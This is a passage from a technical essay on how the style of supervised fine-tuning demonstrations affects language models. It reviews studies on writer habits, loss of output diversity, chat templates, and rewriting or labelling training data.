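Training on varied questions improved scores on questions without the pattern and didn't reduce scores on questions with it. The larger model depended less on the pattern. The effect was largest on DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, for which the researchers used a different model. When trained only on questions such as "How many yards", that model scored 75.7 on questions of that kind and 31.8 on the others. When trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9.

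The full sets were also larger, so variety may not fully explain the better results. The patterns were in the test questions too, and a question that starts "How many" nearly always needs a number, so the DROP model had probably seen few answers of other kinds. A house style for chat responses wouldn't restrict the questions. Still, the results suggest that a model may struggle with a form its training data left out, as LIMA did with structured plans until six relevant demonstrations were added.

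Parmar and colleagues recommend showing writers more varied examples, possibly by giving each writer a different random sample from a growing pool. For demonstrations, different samples could make matters worse, because each writer might imitate the examples they saw. It would be better to give everyone the same contrasting examples, such as a one-line answer to a quick question and a numbered list for a repair, and explain why each form suits its prompt. More examples are not enough on their own, since Quoref's instructions had 11 and workers still overused the pattern.

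### One prompt, six writers

Suppose a user says that the inner tube in their bike tyre goes flat about a day after they pump it up, and asks how to fix it. Three writers follow the checklist from the egg example (acknowledge the question, use full sentences, give any steps in order, stay under 200 words):

- Writer 1: "A tyre that keeps going flat is frustrating. First, take out the inner tube and pump it up. Next, hold it under water and look for bubbles. Finally, patch the hole and remove anything sharp from the tyre."
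- Writer 2: "A slow leak is annoying. First, remove the inner tube and inflate it. Next, put it in a bowl of water and watch for bubbles. Finally, patch the hole and check the tyre for glass or thorns."
- Writer 3: "Having to pump up a tyre every day is a nuisance. First, take out the old inner tube. Next, feel inside the tyre for anything sharp and remove it. Finally, fit a new tube and pump it up."

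Three others have only the judgment-based guidance, to say whatever is most useful at any length:

- Writer 4: "You probably have a small puncture. Take out the tube, pump it up and hold it under water, and bubbles will show you where to put a patch. Before you refit it, feel inside the tyre for a thorn or a bit of glass, because whatever made the first hole could make another."
- Writer 5: "Fit a new tube, but first check the tyre for anything sharp."
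- Writer 6: "Find out where the air escapes. (1) Wet the valve. If it bubbles, replace the tube. (2) If it doesn't, hold the pumped-up tube under water and patch the spot that bubbles. (3) Remove anything sharp from the tyre before you put a tube back in."

| Feature | With the checklist | With judgment-based guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Sympathy in all three | A diagnosis, an instruction, a plan |
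| Layout | Steps in ordinary sentences | A paragraph, a single sentence, a numbered list |
| Length | 37 to 38 words | 12 to 53 words |
| Hedging | None | One "probably" |
| Approach | Two patch the tube, one replaces it | One patches it, one replaces it, one tests the valve first |
| Accuracy | No errors | No errors |
| Fit to the request | All three explain a repair | Two explain a repair, one assumes the user can fit a tube |

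The checklist made the form almost identical but let writers choose their approach, so writer 3 could still recommend a new tube. With judgment-based guidance, the form varied a lot and the approach varied a little more.

Accuracy and fit to the request should not vary. If writer 6 had said to patch the valve, the project should correct the answer, however much variety it wants. Writer 5's answer is borderline because it would suit an experienced cyclist, but someone who has to ask how to fix a flat tyre may not know how to fit a tube. A reviewer should send it back for that reason, not for its length.

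All six answers respond to the same prompt, so the differences between them come from the writers or from chance. A model trained only on the last three would learn that any of three forms might follow a question like this one, but not when each is best. To learn that, it needs other prompts for which the writers make different choices.

### Separating the prompt from the writer

The standard deviation of a feature such as length can't separate the effect of prompts from that of writers. Suppose each of two teams has three writers, who answer one question that needs a full explanation and one that needs little more than yes or no:

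| Team | Words, full explanation | Words, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 100, 90 | 30, 20, 10 |
| B | 110, 60, 10 | 110, 60, 10 |

Both teams average 60 words with a standard deviation of 40.8. But team A's writers adapt to the question, while each writer on team B gives both questions the same length. The law of total variance separates the two cases. For a feature $f$ and a prompt $x$:

$$\text{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}(f \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within a prompt}}$$

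The first term measures how much the average length changes from one prompt to another, and the second measures how much writers differ on the same prompt. For team A, the averages are 100 and 20 words, each 40 from the overall average, so the first term is 1,600. The second is 67. For team B, the first term is 0 and the second is 1,667.

A model trained on team A's answers can learn to predict the length from the question, whereas a model trained on team B's can at best learn that there are three possible lengths. Variation among answers to the same prompt therefore adds SFT loss that no model can remove. Variation between prompts stops adding to the loss once the model has learned which prompts need which form.

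Calculating both terms requires several writers to answer some of the same prompts. Fifty shared prompts with three writers each would take 150 demonstrations, a small part of a dataset of several thousand. InstructGPT's published standard deviations don't separate the two terms.

### The habits of individual writers

Writers' habits matter most when a few people write most of the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three benchmarks in which crowd workers had written questions or sentences. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with and without a label that identified the writer of each example:

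| Benchmark | Writers | Examples | Accuracy without the label (%) | Accuracy with the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

Giving the model the writer's identity helped it predict the correct answer, though the difference on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model could also recognise prolific writers from the text alone. Its scores for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. For MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly across writers, the scores were all below 0.5.

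Some of what the model had learned was specific to the people who wrote its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points when other people had written the test questions. In both of the smaller benchmarks, moving some of a prolific writer's questions into the training set raised accuracy on that writer's other questions by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty alone does not explain the lower accuracy. The same change had little effect on MNLI.

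Like Parmar and colleagues, Geva and colleagues studied benchmark data, not chat demonstrations. Their model read a worker's text and chose an answer, so it could use the worker's habits as clues. In SFT, a user writes the prompt and the demonstration writer's habits appear in the response, so the model usually can't tell in advance which writer's style to use.

The number of demonstrations per writer still matters. InstructGPT's dataset had about 14,400 demonstrations, or roughly 360 for each of the 40 contractors, although the researchers built several demonstrations from some of the contractors' instructions. If one contractor always ended with an offer of further help, that ending would appear hundreds of times in the training data. Dolly's employees wrote only a few records each on average, so no single person's habits could have much influence.

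### What models learned from teachers' comments

Teachers' comments on essays are a good test of whether a model can learn judgment from varied demonstrations, because good teachers correct some problems directly, ask questions about others, and praise what works. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) used 3,021 comments by 61 experienced English teachers in US middle and high schools. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the comments for nine writing assignments, then had them comment on essays from nine others.

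The fine-tuned models overused several of the teachers' strategies:

| Strategy | Teachers' comments (%) | Fine-tuned models' comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any question | 27 | 41.5 |
| Question that implies a problem or an expected answer | 12.5 | 23 |
| Criticism | 19 | 29 |
| Praise | 22 | 27 |

For every type of comment, the models used fewer distinct words than the teachers in text of equal length. They repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often and relied on stock expressions such as "Why is this relevant?" and "Great start!". Such comments fit almost any essay, so a model can produce them without understanding the essay.

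The comments also became less reliable. After fine-tuning, graders judged 75 percent of each model's comments accurate, down from 88 percent for Llama and 82 percent for Qwen. Other language models did most of the grading, and they often marked down teachers' comments for praise and brief corrections, so part of the drop may come from graders penalizing a more human style. The drop is large enough that fine-tuning probably also made the comments somewhat less accurate.

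Tan and colleagues conclude that SFT reproduced the surface of the teachers' comments without the judgment behind them. This seriously weakens the hope that a model will learn judgment from writers who exercise it. But the researchers didn't train a model on comments in a uniform style, so the study can't show that varied comments caused the repetition or the errors. A model trained on uniform comments might have repeated itself even more. The models were also small, and the dataset had only about 50 comments per teacher on average, including those on assignments held out for testing.

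Sampling may explain some of the excess questions. A model that matched the training data perfectly would ask questions in about 27 percent of its comments if the researchers sampled from its unmodified probabilities. They used a temperature of 1 but kept each model's default top-p, a setting that can discard the least likely tokens. A specific comment can be worded in many ways, each fairly unlikely, while a stock question has one likely wording. Discarding unlikely tokens can therefore make stock questions more frequent, much as a low temperature does for styles with a stock opening.

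Even a model that asked questions exactly 27 percent of the time might not have learned when to ask them. Suppose 40 percent of the problems in a set of essays are unclear claims and 60 percent are spelling mistakes. Teachers ask a question about 60 percent of the unclear claims and 5 percent of the spelling mistakes, which makes 27 percent overall. A model that asks about 27 percent of each kind would match that overall rate, but it would ask too rarely about unclear claims and too often about spelling mistakes. To detect this, a developer has to compare the model's rate with the teachers' rate for each kind of problem.

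Some of the teachers' comments relied on information that was not in the prompt. One mentions a formula "we studied in class", and another reads "Same comment as before about citations." These make sense to a student who attended the class or has read the earlier comments. A model that sees only the assignment and the essay can learn to imitate such remarks, but it can't learn to tell when they are true. LIMA's filters removed similar references from its Stack Exchange answers. Writers with good judgment can still produce poor demonstrations if they rely on information the model won't have.

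### Whether the lost consistency is worth keeping

The best argument for a checklist is that a model may not be able to tell why its writers made different choices, and users will then see the form of its answers change for no apparent reason. A checklist prevents this for the features it covers. The teachers' comments strengthen this argument, because those writers were experienced professionals and the models still didn't seem to learn when to use each strategy.

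The argument against a checklist is that some of the variation it removes shows the model things it needs to learn, such as when a one-line answer is enough. An and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn some links between a prompt and the form of its answer from just the 1,000 demonstrations in LIMA. A layout that the user requests is probably much easier to learn than a teacher's decision to ask a question, because the reason for the layout is written in the prompt.

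Which argument is stronger depends on how much of a team's variation is between prompts. A checklist that fixed the length at 60 words would remove 1,600 units of useful variance and 67 units of noise from a team like A, but only noise from a team like B. A real team is likely to be somewhere in between, and may resemble A in length but B in its openings.

A project can therefore apply rules to some features and leave others to judgment. Spelling conventions and opening pleasantries rarely need to depend on the question, so little is lost by setting a rule for them. Length, layout and the amount of hedging often do depend on it, so writers could briefly note why they chose a form, and a reviewer could check that the reason is visible in the prompt. For example, the reviewer would accept "The user asked for a quick answer" but not "I prefer lists".

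## What uniform demonstrations cost in variety

SFT usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. A house style should add to this effect, because training on only one form makes the model less likely to produce others. Researchers have measured how much SFT narrows output in general and how chat formatting affects this narrowing. But none of the studies discussed here compares demonstrations in a house style with freely written ones on the same content, so it is unclear how much a house style adds.

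### How fine-tuning narrows the output

Suppose a pretrained model would answer 40 percent of repair questions with a list, but every demonstration uses paragraphs. Each training step makes lists less likely, with no list demonstrations to offset the decrease. The decreases get smaller as lists become rare, so the model can still produce some lists after a short training run.

Several passes over a small dataset can narrow the output further, even when the demonstrations vary. If writers use lists for 30 percent of prompts, for no reason visible in the prompts, the model's best prediction on the first pass is a 30 percent chance of a list. On later passes, it can reduce its loss by memorising which prompts received one. It may then be too confident about format on new prompts as well.

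### Measuring variety

Researchers usually sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. Some measures count repeated wording, such as the share of word pairs that are distinct. Self-BLEU is a related score from 0 to 100 that rises as answers share more words and phrases. Other measures compare meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers $e_i$, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The semantic diversity of $k$ answers is their average distance:

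$$D = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

Suppose two models each suggest something to do on a Sunday afternoon, three times. The similarities between embeddings are invented:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "Go for a walk." "Take a stroll outside." "Head out on foot." | "Go for a walk." "Go for a swim." "Go for a drive." |
| Distinct word pairs | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
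| Similarity of each pair of answers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Model 1's outputs vary more in wording than model 2's but less in ideas. A house style would tend to produce a model like model 2, so a developer who measured only wording would overestimate how much variety the style removes.

These measures also miss variation between prompts, so a model that adapts its form to each question can still look repetitive.

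### How much variety ordinary SFT removes

In May 2026, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters before and after one pass over Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. Each model wrote ten endings to each of 100 stories and ten answers to each of 129 short requests. Another language model graded quality from 0 to 5. Averaging over the six models gives:

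| Training | Self-BLEU, stories | Quality, stories | Self-BLEU, requests | Quality, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |

Ordinary SFT improved quality but made the answers much more repetitive. The only exception among the 12 comparisons was Qwen3-8B on stories, where the model kept trying to reason step by step before fine-tuning. Results were similar with UltraFeedback, another dataset. The models saw each demonstration only once, so answers can lose variety without repeated passes over the data. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced GEM, also found that ordinary SFT reduced variety.

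Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to two causes. The model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Focal loss addresses the first cause by giving more weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, and GEM addresses the second by keeping the model from becoming too confident. Their own method, Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss, combines the two. For a demonstrated token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is

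$$-g(p)\,\beta \log p^{(\beta)}, \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

Here $p^{(\beta)}$ is the token's probability at temperature $\beta$, and training treats the weight $g(p)$ as a constant. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 3$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.004, and one with probability 0.1 gets about 1.29. Common phrases the model has already learned therefore have almost no further influence on training.

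They set $\beta$ to 0.8, so training fits a sharpened version of the model's probabilities to the demonstrations, which leaves the unsharpened probabilities flatter than the data. Without the focal weight, a 70/30 choice in the data would become about 66/34 in a perfectly trained model. Sampling an ordinary SFT model at a temperature of 1.25 would have the same effect. The researchers note that training stops short of this ideal in practice, so the two methods can differ. Still, they sampled every model at temperature 1 in these tests, and a fairer comparison would have included ordinary SFT at a higher temperature. Both partial remedies increased variety, but this is weak evidence for the two causes, since anything that flattens the probabilities would increase variety.

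The extra variety helped in maths. On one test, TOFU raised pass@16 by 5 to 8 points in three models, although the average attempt was slightly less likely to succeed. But more variety isn't always better, since a fourth modified loss reduced Self-BLEU on short requests to about 3 and quality fell to 2.2.

### Whether the narrowing is inevitable

With enough data, SFT can make a model more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

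$$C = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split evenly between four answers, $C$ is 0.25. If a model gives one of them 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, $C$ is 0.52. The model's $C$ is 2.1 times the people's, so its effective number of choices is less than half theirs.

The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10 percent of 1 for every model on every survey. The fourth model started closest to 1, but a small amount of data raised its ratio, to 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered. On programming problems, two models began with solutions more varied than people's and two with less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level of variety.

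These results count against the idea that SFT inevitably narrows a model's output, but surveys are an unusually favourable case. Many people answer the same question by choosing from a short list, so the data shows the spread of answers directly. A demonstration dataset typically has only one long response per prompt. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in $C$ between model and data can't exceed the square root of the divergence between them, but this guarantees little for long responses. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 400 tokens, which gives a bound of 2 on the gap, while $C$ can never exceed 1.

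A well-trained model inherits the variety of its data, so training on a house style narrows its output. More demonstrations can correct narrowing caused by having too few, but not narrowing caused by a house style, because every new demonstration follows the same rules.

### What narrows, and how much of it matters

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its stages of training. A version fine-tuned on reasoning from two teachers kept 38 percent of the pretrained model's semantic diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. A second version, fine-tuned from the first on responses from several sources, kept 62 percent, so its data restored variety that earlier training had removed. The higher figure may not come from having more writers, because the versions also differed in other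 ways, such as the second having no reasoning traces. The second version's advantage disappeared after preference training and RL, when the first kept 38 percent of the original diversity and the second kept 34 percent.

The loss was in meaning rather than wording. On creative writing prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the pretrained model to 0.20 in the finished reasoning model, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A house style mostly restricts wording and layout, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of a loss like this one. (The low starting figure may partly reflect pretrained models' tendency to repeat themselves.)

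Some of the lost variety came from losing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions about form, 83 percent of the loss remained. On three maths tests, 57 to 64 percent remained, and on one coding test less than 10 percent did. A developer who compares the variety of all answers from a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version will therefore often overestimate the harm.

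### The effect of the chat format

Chat models receive prompts in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same requests with and without this template. Output was more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, semantic diversity on a story-completion task was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the template evidently causes some of the loss of variety.

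They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset in different formats. Training and testing without a template gave more variety than using the standard one on eight of nine tasks. When the template was chosen randomly from several, variety rose on four tasks and fell on five. However, this mixture scored higher than the standard template on all six tests of other abilities, including 53.4 percent against 30.9 on following instructions. These are single runs, but they give no sign that good performance requires a uniform template.

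The experiment varied the text around the prompt and kept the demonstrated responses the same, so it can't show the effect of a uniform response style. A house style might act as a similar trigger if it always began with the same words, because the opening affects everything the model writes after it.

Asking for variety restored only some of it. Yun and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to be creative, with the template in place:

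| Task | Template | Template, asked to be creative | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.368 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.300 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.329 | 0.343 | 0.477 |
| Short stories (ROCStory) | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.377 |

The request restored nearly all the variety in simple sentences but only 9 to 16 percent of what the template had removed from stories. But when the researchers left the template out, a reward model gave lower scores to the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of general questions.

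### Patterns copied where they do not fit

A model can also learn a form so well that it applies it where it is harmful. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. They looked for tokens in the fine-tuned models' output that the pretrained model would have ranked below third. With LoRA, these were mainly stylistic words and openers, such as "typically" and "However", while with full fine-tuning they were words of all kinds.

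They also found that Llama 2 7B, after full fine-tuning on LIMA's long answers, wrote at length even when it lacked the knowledge to do so. Asked about Einstein's work after 1915, it listed real papers and then invented others, including one on the "Quantum Theory of the Zinc Atom". The researchers had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses and trained a second model on the result. Four experts compared the two models' answers:

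| Judgment | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, the long version more detailed and preferred | 11.5 |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5 |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5 |
| Only the long version invented facts to extend its answer | 32.5 |
| Only the long version got the core facts wrong | 18.0 |

In half of the cases, only the model trained on long answers made things up. But the experts had no category for cases where only the short version was wrong, so the study probably exaggerates the difference. The remedy was also a consistent style, but a shorter one. The danger for a project is therefore a house style that requires more detail than the model can supply, and a checklist with a minimum length could easily create one.

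Fine-tuned models sometimes copied content too. One gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English. The phrase came from a demonstration about Spokane, which hosts a very large basketball tournament. Ghosh and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the phrases that experts marked as false or unhelpful appeared in the training data. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than the Spokane example, since ordinary phrases appear in any large dataset.

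Later work casts doubt on their claim that LoRA learns little besides style. Skobelev and colleagues used LoRA in their survey experiments, and it changed how often models gave each answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko also used a version of LoRA, and their models still became much more repetitive. After ordinary SFT, one model told nearly the same joke each time. The study of teachers' comments found similar repetition of stock phrases.

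### When a narrow default is acceptable

For many products, predictable form is an advantage. Daily users of a support assistant learn where to find the answer, and programs can read the output more easily. Most users also see only one answer to a question, so they may never notice that other answers would have been similar. In the Olmo 3 study, a model grader chose the finished models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the finished models' stories were much more alike.

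A model with a narrow default style may still be able to write differently. Removing the chat template brought back variety without retraining, and LIMA could follow a structure named in the prompt after training on six such demonstrations. "Use a table" is probably easier to follow than "be creative" because it specifies the form. A house style is therefore a fairly safe default if the demonstrations also include requests for other forms and responses that follow them.

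Losing variety matters more when a user wants several different ideas, or when many people ask the same question on which reasonable people disagree. It also matters when a developer samples many answers and picks the best. On grade-school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained Olmo 3 model's accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4. The reasoning model had little room to improve because it was already right 93 percent of the time, but choosing among 16 nearly identical answers could not have helped much anyway.

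To find out what a house style itself costs, a developer should compare two fine-tuned models, one trained on free-form demonstrations and the other on the same content rewritten in the house style. Suppose the effective number of choices, $1/C$, came out like this:

| Model | Layouts per prompt | Ideas per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned on free-form demonstrations | 3.0 | 2.5 |
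| Fine-tuned on house-style demonstrations | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In this case, SFT would account for most of the lost ideas, and the house style would remove 1.8 layouts and almost no ideas. Whether those layouts were worth keeping depends on whether the free-form model had used them for the right prompts.

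## Making varied demonstrations consistent after they are written

A developer can let writers use their own styles and still train a model that answers in one style. Before training, another model can rewrite the demonstrations, or the developer can label each one with its style. Later training can then favour one style. Rewriting and labelling have both improved models in experiments, though probably not because they made the data more uniform.

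### Rewriting by another model

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes a full procedure for rewriting responses. The researchers divided prompts into 46 kinds of task, such as writing an email, and wrote a format for each. A classifier assigns each prompt to a task. ChatGPT then receives the prompt, the original response and the format, and rewrites the response only if it judges that the format suits the request. For five kinds of task that depend heavily on facts, ChatGPT also receives search results. The researchers exempted some tasks, including stories and poems, because no standard format suits them.

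Automatic checks then compare each rewrite with the original. The original stays in the dataset if the rewrite is less than half as long, if only one of the two contains code, or if the rewrite of an exam problem lacks the correct result.

In one example, the question is how many three-digit numbers below 500 have at least two identical digits. The original answer subtracts 288 from 400 in two paragraphs. The rewrite has five sections with headings and gives the answer, 112, twice.

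The most relevant results for a writing project come from No Robots, a set of 10,000 demonstrations written by skilled annotators. The procedure rewrote 15.9 percent of the responses, and the average length stayed at about 212 tokens. After this change, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, rose from 44.3 to 48.1 percent for Llama 2 13B and from 44.2 to 48.3 percent for Mistral 7B. Either gain alone could be chance, but the win rate rose in all six pairings of student model and dataset, by an average of 2.8 points.

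Uniformity is a doubtful explanation for these gains. In the Alpaca dataset, the full procedure rewrote 29.9 percent of the responses, but using rewrites for only 5 percent of the data gave about two-thirds of the benefit. A dataset with a few restyled responses is probably less uniform than the original. The search results may also have contributed. On the Open-Platypus dataset, the overall chat score was 6.18 for both the original responses and rewrites made without search results, and 6.24 for the full rewrites. These differences are tiny, but they provide no evidence that restyling alone helped on that dataset.

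The gains in maths were much larger. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.8 to 56.6 percent when the researchers rewrote every training solution. The rewrites were also two and a half times as long (328 tokens compared with 131), but the researchers argue that good organisation matters more than length. Both explanations concern how well each solution is written, so neither requires the solutions to resemble each other.

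### Rewriting by the student

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the student model rewrite its own training data. They gave it each original response as a "reference answer" and prompted it to write its own response using that as a guide. For maths, they used a program to compare the final answers and kept the original response if the answers differed.

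The student in most of their experiments was Llama 2 7B Chat, a finished chat model. Before this training, it won 66.0 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval and responded safely to 88.9 percent of harmful requests with a jailbreak attached (text designed to defeat its safety training). These are its scores afterwards:

| Demonstrations | Win rate, originals (%) | Win rate, rewrites (%) | Safe under jailbreak, originals (%) | Safe under jailbreak, rewrites (%) |
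|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 41.3 | 59.4 | 58.1 | 78.1 |
| Dolly | 22.1 | 61.6 | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| Alpaca | 27.6 | 65.1 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| OpenHermes | 65.3 | 72.9 | 61.5 | 87.5 |

Rewriting helped in every case, but only the OpenHermes rewrites raised the win rate above its starting point. In the other cases, rewriting mostly kept fine-tuning from damaging a model that was already good at chat. A pretrained model has less chat ability to lose, and it may also be too poor at following instructions to do the rewriting.

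Familiarity explains these results better than uniformity. Performance improved as the researchers replaced more of the originals with rewrites. An even mixture of the two is the least uniform dataset in that series, so if uniformity were the main cause, performance should have fallen before it recovered.

Having the student rewrite the demonstrations can also help with the skill being trained. The student scored 29.4 percent on GSM8K before training, 31.9 percent after training on the original solutions, and 34.4 percent after training on its own rewrites.

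### What rewriting can break

Rewriting the answers about the flat bike tyre in a uniform style can change their content. Writer 4 said "You probably have a small puncture", and a rewriter could easily drop "probably", which would present a reasonable guess as fact. Writer 6 advised replacing the tube only if the valve bubbles, and a rewriter that puts everything in the order "first, next, finally" may lose that condition. Writer 5's single sentence doesn't explain how to fit a tube, so a rewriter that must produce several steps has to invent some.

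The automatic checks would miss all of these errors, since they cover length, code and final answers. A rewrite can also leave information out, as GPT-3.5's version of the FIFA answer did. A developer should therefore have people compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. If they find no errors in 200 randomly chosen pairs, the true error rate is probably below 1.5 percent.

The rewriter may also remove a form that the writer chose for a good reason. *Reformatted Alignment* reduces this risk by using a different format for each kind of task and letting the rewriter leave a response unchanged. When the researchers made the rewriter change every response in Open-Platypus, the chat score fell from 6.24 to 6.17 and the average on two knowledge tests fell from 41.4 to 39.8. They suspect that the forced rewrites did not fit what some questions required.

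A rewriter would make fewer such mistakes if it knew why the writer had chosen a form. *VISA* (2026) trains a dedicated model to rewrite answers towards chosen values. To build its training data, the researchers had a model score the values in each response, and gave that model human annotators' explanations of their preferences as ground truth. They report that the explanations made the scores much more consistent with what the annotators meant. Writers' notes on why they chose a form could help a rewriter in a similar way, though *VISA* dealt only with values.

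Editing only the openings is much safer than rewriting whole responses, and it may have a large effect for so few words. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) proposes that introductory phrases have a disproportionate influence because they are hard to predict and so produce large updates. If so, a developer who removes them during clean-up changes what the model learns as well as how the responses look. But that influence should fade once a stock opening becomes familiar to the model.

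### Why prompt format is a different question

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied the consistency of prompt formats in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*. They noted that one dataset may ask for a summary with a full description of the task, while another just has "Summarize:". They gave GPT-3.5 a few handmade pairs of instructions, one in each format, and had it convert the rest.

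Their student was a version of Google's T5 model. In one experiment, they trained it on prompts in a single detailed format and tested it on prompts from four other collections. In another, they mixed prompt formats in the training data and tested the student on the detailed format. These are the average shares of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Prompts converted | No conversion (%) | Conversion by simple rules (%) | Conversion by GPT-3.5 (%) |
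|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 4.6 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Training prompts | 38.2 | 38.8 | 38.7 |

The large gain in the first row shows how badly a model can do when it is trained on only one prompt format and tested on another. The gain may also partly reflect extra information, because the detailed format included a worked example and the rules added one to the test prompts. The second row is more relevant to mixed training data, and it shows a benefit of about half a point. With far fewer training tasks, the benefit was 1.5 to 2.4 points.

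Even the larger figures are weak evidence about responses, because SFT normally teaches a model to read prompts, not to write them. Users decide how prompts look, and a model trained on only one prompt format may fail when users write differently. Developers do control the style of responses, but a model with only one response style fails differently, by answering in a form that doesn't suit the request.

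### Labelling the source or style

Developers can label each demonstration's style without changing the writers' text. The label is a tag or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and the developer later uses the same label to request that style.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, applied this to about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, some 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with GPT-3.5. The text that marks each speaker's turn also named the source. The researchers gave GPT-4's conversations more weight in the loss:

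$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y,c)} w_c \,\log p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is the source, and the weight $w_c$ is 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. After training, they always used the GPT-4 label. These are the average win rates of Llama 2 13B on three chat tests:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 60.5 |
| Neither (ordinary SFT) | 52.7 |
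| Ordinary SFT, GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 |
| Ordinary SFT, GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8 |

Adding labels alone to ordinary SFT raised the score by 21 points. The model trained with labels also beat the one trained only on GPT-4 conversations, so it evidently learned something useful from the GPT-3.5 data without taking on its lower quality.

GPT-4 supplied about 9 percent of the conversations, and a model that matched each source in proportion would score about 45 percent. The model trained without labels scored 52.7 percent, so there is no sign that mixing itself did harm. The mixture's weakness was that most of it came from the worse source, and the label let the developer ask for the better one. A label that separates two equally good writers would not give this advantage.

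In their mode-conditioning experiments, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan trained students on maths solutions from two strong teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They added a phrase to each example naming its teacher, and at test time they used each label for half of the attempts. Students trained on the mixture without labels at best matched students trained on the better teacher alone. When given many attempts, students trained on the labelled mixture outperformed both, by up to 15 percent for OLMo2 7B.

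The gain comes from spreading attempts evenly. If the two approaches succeed on a problem with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}$$

Suppose one approach works 40 percent of the time and the other never does. Eight attempts, four under each label, have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success. Without labels, the chance is 83 percent if the model uses each approach half the time. It falls to 63 percent if the model uses one approach 90 percent of the time and that approach is equally likely to be the right or the wrong one. Labels therefore help most when the model uses one approach too often, and they matter little to a user who sees a single answer.

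That may be why labels did not improve accuracy in the graph-search experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, where the model trained without labels already used both strategies. Li, Song and colleagues also mention prefix-conditioned SFT, a 2026 method by Fan and colleagues that puts a specific prefix before each response to stop different kinds of response from interfering with each other during training. The graph-search results suggest that this interference doesn't always occur.

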